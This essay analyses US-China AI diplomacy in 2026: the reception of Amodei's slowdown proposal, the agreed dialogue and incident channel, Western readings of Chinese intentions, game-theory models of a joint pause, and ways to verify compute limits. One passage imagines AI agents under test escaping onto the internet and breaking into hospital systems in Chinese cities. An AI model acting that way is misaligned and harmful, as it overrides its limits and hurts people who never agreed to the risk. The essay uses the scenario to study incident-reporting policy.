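Combining chip controls with a slowdown makes sense from an American point of view. Chip controls help preserve the American lead, and a longer lead lets American companies slow down for safety and still be ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice that lead, which to a Chinese official meant that China would stay behind.

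### What Beijing said in reply

The *Global Times* responded first, in a 13 September editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Because the editorial appeared in a tabloid, it did not commit any official to anything.

The Foreign Ministry replied the next day, when a journalist asked about the essay at its regular press conference. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interest.

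Guo's answer is more authoritative than the editorial but less substantive. In the remarks that Castillo and Chan quote, he objected to how Amodei treated China, but did not say whether AI was developing too quickly or name any terms on which China would consider a slowdown. Headlines about Beijing rejecting a slowdown therefore went further than he did.

It is less clear whether the Commerce Ministry was answering Amodei or the security agencies. Stan reports, from the *Global Times*, that the ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". But Castillo and Chan link the ministry's similar complaint about an American monopoly to the accusations of distillation. Chen Yixin's essay on AI risks came out the day after Amodei's, too soon to be a considered response.

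### The Chinese objections

Chinese critics objected most directly to the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation but openly sought to widen that lead. Xiang described the plan fairly, and some Americans consider such terms unworkable. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

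Whether a slowdown preserves a lead depends on its form. If American laboratories were four months ahead and both countries agreed to cap capability at a certain level, Chinese laboratories would reach the cap about four months after the Americans, and the two would then be equal. If both countries instead agreed to improve their models at the same reduced rate, the Chinese would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Amodei's second step concerns the rate of progress, so Chinese readers had reason to expect a slowdown that would keep China behind.

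Another objection concerned export controls. Lizzi C. Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. She thought each country wanted to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

But lifting the controls might not be enough to persuade Beijing, because it had limited imports of Nvidia's H200 itself. Beijing probably cares more about not depending on American permission than about getting any particular processor. Amodei's proposed measures against smuggling and remote access would still hurt Chinese laboratories in the meantime.

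Critics also distrusted an American company that wanted to help write the rules. Stan reports that Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, pointed to the company's rivalry with China's open-source developers. Liu Shaoshan, who heads research on robots and other embodied AI at the Shenzhen Institute, argued more broadly that once people describe AI as a technology that determines national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". That may help explain why Chinese commentators treated one executive's essay as a statement of American strategy.

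The plan gives this complaint some support. Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards among themselves, and China would probably see them only once they were settled. Beijing prefers global bodies that it helps found, such as the organisation established in Shanghai in July. But Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its warning false, and the company opened itself to outside evaluators before asking Chinese companies to do anything.

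### The Washington visit in two records

The U.S. and Chinese governments prepared for Xi's visit through their trade officials. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on an incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges during the trade consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive", and diplomats often use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed.

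In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss a slower pace for AI in their September dialogue. It thought that a way to define urgent safety concerns, together with shared AI research, might help keep AI under human control despite the two countries' competition.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet of the results, and Xinhua confirmed the main AI items on 26 September. The table compares the White House's version, as Berkowitz reports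 it, with Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | White House, reported by Berkowitz | Xinhua | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next meeting by November | A dialogue on AI to exchange views on risks and benefits, next round in November | Both |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents | Both |
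| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Uses "artificial intelligence" throughout | Only the American side |
| Joint guardrails on developing AI | None mentioned | None mentioned | Neither |

The two governments disagree over the dialogue's name, and the American version, "super intelligence dialogue," does not show that Beijing has accepted that AI far surpassing people is coming. Superintelligence usually means such AI in technical writing, but nothing in Xinhua's notice supports that reading. Trump also uses the term for AI in general, so even the American version may refer only to ordinary models.

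Both governments described the AI agreements much more loosely than some of the trade deals. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that China committed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, a commitment customs officials can check. The AI agreements contain no comparable quantity, and neither government promised to delay a model or let the other inspect a laboratory.

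Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said, as he had in July, that it must develop under human control.

The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This work could eventually matter as much as the AI channel, because the PLA ignored an American request for a call as recently as late 2024.

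### What the incident channel still lacks

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, and that either side should be able to send them about its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In September, Berkowitz had found it similarly unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

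These details would matter if AI agents being tested at an American laboratory got onto the internet and broke into hospital computers in several Chinese cities. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

Without an agreed threshold, the laboratory and the American government would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. They might wait until they knew how much damage the agents had done, and by then Chinese officials could have reached their own conclusion. A threshold based on behaviour, such as agents attacking outside systems without instructions, would produce earlier warnings than one based on damage, but also more false alarms.

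The warning would then have to reach someone who could use it. A diplomat could pass it on but probably could not judge whether the technical explanation was true. In China, the Ministry of State Security would be more likely than the Foreign Ministry to investigate foreign hacking, so a warning delayed at the Foreign Ministry might reach the investigators too late to influence them.

It is also unclear what either government would owe the other after the first message. China would want the United States to shut the agents down and hand over records of what they had done. Those records could reveal how capable the model was or how the laboratory tests its systems, so the United States would have reason to send as little as possible. In return, it might want China to delay retaliation while engineers stopped the attack. Neither government has publicly accepted any of these duties.

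Open-weight models create another difficulty. Bessent spoke of each side's own models, but anyone can download and run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If criminals in a third country used it for an attack, the Chinese government might not learn of it before the Americans did. The two sides would need to decide whether each government must report every incident involving its country's models, or only those it can observe or control.

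Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Such a hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not restrict what either country builds. The two governments would use the AI channel only after something had gone wrong. If it worked, it might give them shared evidence of dangerous behaviour, which they would need before agreeing on limits.

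### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

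This account of what Xi accepted comes from the American side, so it should carry less weight than the dialogue and the channel, which both governments announced. If it is accurate, Xi went further than in his 2024 statement with President Biden, which covered the decision to use nuclear weapons. What he accepted might also apply to choosing targets or launching conventional missiles.

However, "involve" is a weak word, because a commander who spends two seconds approving a computer's choice of target is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The *PLA Daily* already says that human commanders keep final authority, so a general promise of this kind would require little change from the PLA, which could still adopt better models as quickly as it could get them.

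The dialogue promised for November would be broader, and Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight. Assessment before deployment comes closest to a slowdown, because a government that finds a dangerous capability could delay the release. Chinese regulators already test public chatbots before release, so Beijing could probably agree to the principle without changing much. Accepting American views on what to test for, or testing models that companies keep for internal use, would be a larger step.

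On 17 November EconoTimes still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place before December, so the dialogue is not yet evidence that Beijing will accept limits. The understanding in Shenzhen isn't evidence of that either, since it concerns who makes military decisions and not how fast companies develop models.

### Why Beijing's willingness remains untested

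Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown on 13 September, a day before the Foreign Ministry did. He played down the idea that his administration should step in, and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump was the only American who could have offered Beijing a reciprocal slowdown, and he had already shown that he didn't want one when Guo spoke.

Washington supported some safety measures. By Amodei's account, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for American companies, advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. He also welcomed the hotline with China. But evaluators can monitor a laboratory without slowing it, and in November he was still asking for American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without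 people directing the work.

Beijing was therefore responding to a private proposal that denied China advanced chips and promised to protect the American lead. Its criticism is good evidence that it dislikes those terms, but much weaker evidence of how it would answer an American president who offered to restrain American laboratories if China restrained its own.

Still, Beijing could have made that offer itself. Trump would probably have refused, and China would have looked like the more responsible power with little risk. A leadership that urgently wanted a slowdown might have taken the opportunity, so Beijing's preference for talks and an incident channel is some evidence that it does not urgently want one. But Chinese leaders may instead have held back to avoid looking as if they were struggling. They have good reason to avoid that impression, because a rival may press harder if the country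 in second place asks everyone to slow down.

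## How Western governments and researchers have read China's intentions, 2018 to 2026

Trump opposed a slowdown in September 2026 because he thought it would make the United States lose its lead over China. American officials had held some version of that belief since about 2018. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes the argument people in the AI industry usually make, which is that America should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Many of the people who told Thompson this had first admitted that they were not experts on China.

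### China as a determined rival

The first Trump administration built much of its China technology policy around military-civil fusion. In May 2020 it barred graduate students and researchers tied to institutions that supported fusion. That November it banned Americans from investing in companies it associated with the Chinese military. The administration's best evidence was China's own policy documents, but these did not support the further claim that companies had no choice.

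President Biden's administration kept the same basic view. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its use of supercomputers in weapons design and surveillance. The chip restrictions covered the whole country rather than a list of military buyers, because officials did not trust civilian buyers to keep the chips away from the PLA. This evidence was about military modernization, not artificial general intelligence.

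Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In 2026 Amodei similarly described his goal as keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to The News International.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shifted attention from weapons to superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length set of essays from June 2024, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that China could still get there first. Most of his evidence was about China's ability to compete. It could make fairly advanced chips, build power stations quickly, and steal secrets from poorly guarded American laboratories. His account of China's intentions was mostly a forecast that the Party would make an extraordinary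 effort once it recognized the importance of general intelligence. He also wanted the United States to have a long lead, because a country only two months ahead would have little time for safety precautions.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission's nearly 800-page report mentions general intelligence only a handful of times, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it, and contains no evidence that China was racing to build it too. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but that statement was about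 critical technologies in general.

American politicians had made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The warning helped justify a large military build-up, but the United States then turned out to have far more long-range missiles.

By 2026 Helberg's claim was closer to the truth, at least for companies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take general intelligence and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. But the companies' ambitions are weak evidence of the intentions of the state, whose targets are mostly about adopting AI.

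The belief that America must race China or lose to it also shaped influential forecasts. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in which the Americans think they "will catastrophically lose to China" unless they keep developing more capable AI.

### The case that the race is partly a Western story

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that talk of an AI race could lead governments and companies to neglect safety and avoid cooperation, even if nobody was racing. The paper also warned that a real race would increase the pressure to do so and could lead to conflict, and that the winner might gain dangerous power over everyone else.

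Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to superintelligence, and that American policies based on this idea could help start such a race. The second claim is hard to test. DeepSeek has aimed at general intelligence since its founding in 2023, so the commission's 2024 report did not create that ambition. American export controls probably had more effect on the government, by making self-reliance in chips more urgent.

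Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, studied China's intentions by reading its policy documents. In 2024 Sheehan found that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. A year later, Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. Such documents are better evidence of what officials worry about than of what they would give up to reduce the danger. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. It would presumably require much less trust in Chinese intentions than a treaty.

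Others wanted to correct what they saw as American ignorance. Tse (2025), the founder of Concordia AI, argued against the view that the United States need not care about AI safety because China does not. *Nathan Goes to China*, from the podcast Cognitive Revolution, reports that Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 AI safety papers a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database. The podcast's host complained that no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university.

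MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gathers encouraging statements, such as Zeng Yi's warning to the United Nations Security Council about human extinction. MIRI is an American research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence. A collection of promising signals cannot show how common such views are, and many of the speakers are scientists without authority over policy.

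### Do Western safety arguments work in China?

In 2026 some Western campaigners began to doubt that their methods would work in China. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs published *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) suggests cultural reasons, including a deep cynicism about human nature and a nationalism rooted in memories of humiliation by foreign powers. If this is right, many Chinese people would suspect a trick if an American company asked everyone to slow down for humanity's sake. But alkjash moved to the United States at the age of four and says the essay is based on intuitions and anecdotes, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese officials think.

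In *How China became climate-pilled*, Kyle Chan (2026) draws a more hopeful comparison with climate policy. He argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the late 2000s that climate change was a serious problem for China itself, and that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. As evidence that the concern about climate is sincere, he notes that China is trying to move away from its abundant coal, whereas a country worried only about imported fuel would burn more of it. But clean energy also gave China a huge export industry, and slower AI development would offer no such reward.

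Some evidence suggests that Western arguments at least reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 mainland media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were generally credible and conveyed the essays' urgency, but they often avoided discussing competition with the United States and the Party's control. After Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk in April 2026, a widely republished Chinese commentary stressed his fears and his proposal for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. The study is evidence against the claim that these ideas cannot cross the language barrier, but it does not show that they changed any official's mind.

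### Is Chinese safety language only diplomacy?

The same Sanders panel can also look like propaganda. Two Chinese experts who help Beijing with AI governance spoke on it by video. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, treat their appearance as part of a diplomatic "offensive". They argue that China presents itself to developing countries as a provider of fair rules while promoting standards that help its own companies and raise costs for American ones. At home, they argue, China has treated model safety mainly as a way to protect the regime. They still want Washington to take part in global rule-making, because Beijing will gain influence if the United States stays away.

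In a harsher version of this argument, Beijing talks about safety to slow its rivals or to get export controls lifted. If so, such talk should be weaker or absent in texts the Party writes for its own officials.

The study guide to the Third Plenum of 2024 is the best evidence against this view. It told Chinese officials to give up growth that sacrifices safety, in stronger words than the Party used in the decision it translated for foreigners. The CAC's framework of September 2026 also addresses specific risks. It covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, according to Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI cited by The News International. But the framework is weaker evidence, because China has published earlier versions in English and clearly expects foreigners to read them.

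Other domestic texts support Wong and Fedasiuk's point about the regime. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, observes that Chen Yixin's essay puts social stability first and never mentions human extinction. The filing standard, which companies must meet, tests for political content but not for loss of control. Chinese officials can therefore be sincere about safety without meaning by it what an American researcher would hope.

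It seems likely that some Chinese officials have real fears about AI and that the government also uses those fears to seek advantage, as other governments do. China's behaviour in 2026 does not fit a plot to slow its rivals. A government with that aim would have welcomed Amodei's essay and tried to hold American companies to it, but the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering. It is more plausible that China wants to loosen export controls, since Xi, Chen and *Qiushi* all attacked technological barriers in the same texts in which they discussed AI's dangers. But Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 when it could have bought more, which counts against this motive too.

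### Mistakes that readers keep making

Readers often mistake a single official's view for the state's. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come directly from Xi, because scientists and other thinkers help shape it. A hopeful reader who quotes Zeng Yi and a pessimist who quotes Chen Yixin both have real evidence, but only about one part of the system. Headlines about America can mislead in the same way. The Decoder's headline attributed the Manhattan Project proposal to Congress, but an advisory commission made it. A Chinese analyst who relied on the headline would have thought that American legislators had chosen to race.

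Translating *anquan* only as "safety" makes Chinese and Western views seem closer than they are. Wong and Fedasiuk cite an "AI Safety Benchmark" from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, that includes questions about territorial sovereignty and sensitive history. But always translating the word as "security" would hide the passages about runaway systems. "Human control" is similarly ambiguous. Lee asks whether Xi means people's control over machines, the Party's control over people, or both.

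Many Americans also assume that Chinese leaders think about AI the way Americans do. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret each new result in terms of how close general intelligence is, whereas Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect general intelligence to develop through contact with the physical world, as in robotics. She suggests that America imagines a future based on the chips it already has, and China one based on its existing manufacturing. In the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan finds it hard to call AI development a race because the two countries' goals differ so much.

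An American negotiator who offered to prevent an intelligence explosion might overestimate how much Beijing would concede in return. But Chinese laboratories increasingly talk about AI self-improvement, and someone convinced that China cares only about using AI in factories would miss that change.

Silence in China is especially easy to misread because it can come from agreement, caution or censorship. The lack of public opposition to fast AI development does not prove that people support it. A company may also be silent about the risks without ignoring them. Lee notes, for example, that DeepSeek was reportedly testing its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

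Trump has made claims about China's position that Beijing has not publicly confirmed. Before his September talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Lee. Chinese officials had criticised Amodei's terms but had said little about the right pace of development. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Xi may have told Trump both things in private, but without confirmation from Beijing, Trump's statements are better evidence of how he understood Xi than of what Xi would accept.

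### How a reading became policy in September 2026

American leaders cited China almost as soon as Amodei's essay appeared. On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He said companies could choose to slow down on their own.

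Trump also argued on 13 September that winning the AI race would help deal with AI's risks, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) quotes him saying of the American lead that he wanted "to keep it that way". He later called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to slow AI to this rivalry and thinks major safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident.

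None of these statements included evidence of what Beijing wanted. Johnson could argue against a unilateral pause without such evidence, because Chinese laboratories a few months behind could catch up whatever their government intended. A coordinated slowdown, however, depends on whether China would also accept limits. Johnson expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another", but he rejected an international agency to regulate AI.

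In Thompson's interview, Sheehan says Treasury Secretary Bessent believes that if China achieved superintelligence first, it could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan agrees that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep going even though both might prefer to stop. But he doubts that superintelligence would bring such a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept.

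Much of the American disagreement depends on this point. If Bessent is right, even a small chance of Chinese cheating could justify refusing a deal, whereas if Sheehan is right, the United States could survive some cheating and might accept an agreement it could only partly verify. Better knowledge of Chinese intentions would not settle the disagreement, because Bessent fears what China could do after a breakthrough.

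### How Chinese commentators read American appeals

Many Chinese commentators were equally suspicious of the United States, and Thompson's argument has a Chinese version. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. Liu expected AI to match him at this work within a year, but thought stopping would achieve nothing because other companies' models would improve anyway. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, just as many Americans do not want China to. Liu is only one engineer, but his post went viral.

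State-linked commentators doubted American motives before Amodei published his essay. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China (reported in Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

A *Global Times* article described both sides of the American debate over slowing AI as trying to contain China. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) republished it on 24 September. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said officials who opposed a moratorium wanted to preserve American hegemony, while companies that wanted a slowdown hoped to keep competitors from catching up. Li Yong, a researcher at a trade association, called talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

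Anyone who takes both a U.S. slowdown and a U.S. refusal to slow down as proof of hostility leaves Washington no way to show goodwill. Some Americans reason similarly about China when they dismiss its safety statements as a trick and treat the absence of such statements as proof that it is racing.

Trump also said that restraint would help only China, while the *Global Times*'s experts said it would hold China back. Each could be right about a different proposal. A unilateral American pause would help Chinese laboratories catch up, but Amodei's plan could hold them back because it combined slower development with tighter controls on their chips.

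The Chinese critics had good reason to object to those terms, but their objections did not show the danger was invented. Ma also predicted that no company would slow down. OpenAI's later training pause and Anthropic's delay were small steps, but they went against his prediction.

Lack of information does not fully explain Chinese suspicion. According to Cognitive Revolution, one large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read the American safety debate every day and write a report on it. Better translation might help with misunderstandings over words like *anquan*, but Chinese readers could understand Amodei perfectly and still dislike his plan.

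Thorbecke therefore proposes that the two governments keep safety talks separate from their economic dispute and each use them to learn what the other fears. They have not yet separated the two issues, since trade officials handled the AI talks before Xi's September visit.

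## What a joint slowdown would require from Beijing and Washington

Before agreeing to slow down, each government would have to guess what the other would do and how much of it inspectors could confirm. The numbers in the first two examples below are invented.

### How beliefs about the rival decide the outcome

Suppose China and the United States can each pause frontier development or race. Each government values the possible results as follows.

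| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 7 | 4 |

A joint pause is best for both sides and is worth 10 to each. Racing alone is worth only 7, because the lead comes with a risk of losing control of the system. If both race, each gets 4, and a side that pauses alone gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. Pausing is the better choice only if 10*p* is greater than 4 + 3*p*, which means that *p* must exceed 4/7, or about 57 percent.

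If a government sees a 50 percent chance that its rival will pause, its expected payoff is 5 from pausing and 5.5 from racing. It therefore races, even though it would most prefer a joint pause. If its rival reasons the same way, both race, and each sees the other's racing as confirmation that it chose correctly.

If the value of racing alone rises from 7 to 12, racing is worth 4 + 8*p*, and pausing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a government certain that its rival will pause does better by racing, so reassurance alone can't produce a pause.

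Verification can help by making secret racing less rewarding. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a secret project early, after which both sides race and get 4. Racing alone is then worth 8 on average instead of 12. The side that pauses also does better, averaging 2 instead of 0, because half the time it finds out and gets 4. Pausing is now the better choice if *p* exceeds 1/2. With a 75 percent chance of detection, *p* has to exceed only 1/5. At 25 percent or less, pausing is never the better choice.

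Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the first version a trust dilemma; the second is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, because a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also make the race extremely dangerous.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how uncertain the technology is. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it less, they may face a trust dilemma, or racing may become the only stable outcome. It is also possible that the leader pauses out of fear while the follower races to overtake it.

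In this model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are almost level, so China's lag of only three or four months on general measures makes a pause harder. A pause is easier when winning is worth less. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who expects superintelligence to give the winner a decisive advantage, would put the value of racing alone at 12 or more. Sheehan, who doubts this, would put it lower.

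Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, but they rely largely on open letters and on surveys of researchers and the Western public. These are weak evidence of what Xi or the Central Military Commission thinks. *Qiushi*'s warning about human survival is more relevant, though it is only one article.

It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders think they are in a race to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of such a race. But some Chinese scholars think in terms of winning and losing. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford*, reports one academic's warning that China must overhaul how it innovates or risk a decline in power that could affect its leverage over Taiwan.

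### What a unilateral pause would cost

Suppose American laboratories are 8 months ahead and stop improving their models for 6 months. If Chinese laboratories keep their pace, the lead shrinks to 2 months. But if they slow by 40 percent because they have no stronger models to copy, they make only 3.6 months of progress and the lead is still 4.4 months.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this argument to support American limits, and adds that the limits would also leave Chinese companies with worse algorithms to steal.

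The example assumes that American progress stops completely, that Chinese laboratories slow down on the first day, and that their supply of chips stays the same. Better data could change the result.

- **The starting lead:** With a lead of 4 months, close to recent measurements, the same pause would put China 2 months ahead if it kept its pace. If it lost 40 percent, the United States would still be ahead, but by less than two weeks.
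- **Models already released:** Chinese developers could keep learning from these for a while. If they slowed down only after three months, they would make 4.8 months of progress, and an 8-month lead would shrink to 3.2.
- **Chips:** Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. A week later President Trump allowed sales of some high-end chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). If extra chips raised China's pace by 20 percent, an 8-month lead would shrink to 0.8.
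- **The contribution of distillation:** Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether 40 percent is close. The American crackdown on distillation offers a partial test, because researchers can compare how fast Chinese models improved before and after it. They would have to separate its effect from that of the chip shortage.

The pause could also be partial. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Washington could tighten such limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up.

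In an illustration, AI Futures Project puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75 percent if development goes at full speed, and still at about 40 percent if American regulators limit risk while keeping the United States ahead of China. Slowing down further would probably require Chinese cooperation.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that shocks such as the Cuban Missile Crisis can push rivals to cooperate quickly, but that even then they might do so only if they can check each other's compliance.

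New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre. But China is trying to end its dependence on these suppliers, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories such as SMIC's. Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million would remain unaccounted for even after further work.

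Large data centres are visible from space, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The table gives their size in Nvidia H100 processors or the equivalent.

| Processors | Power needed | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | A large water-cooling plant that looks odd on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
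| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10,000-processor limit rests on a single study, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but states can hide sites deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 processors.

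A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could quickly exceed the strictest proposed limits on training runs, but not the loosest. The proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and laboratories might use 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, the site would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. Better algorithms will make the loose limits less useful, because developers will need less computing to reach the same capability.

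At declared sites, inspectors could measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work to check the owner's description of it. Monitoring devices built into the chips would make this cheaper, but both governments would have to trust the chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 processor, so trust in American hardware is low. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world instead, though this would not cover computers that a state has not declared.

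A limit on training would slow AI less if researchers kept finding better methods, so a joint slowdown might also have to restrict research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research, but cites an estimate that developers worked out about half the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody could reliably detect experiments that small, though researchers need larger, more visible ones to learn which methods work at scale. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects and suggests offering them rewards and their families asylum. China's Ministry of State Security would probably investigate Chinese researchers for espionage if they told foreign inspectors about a state project.

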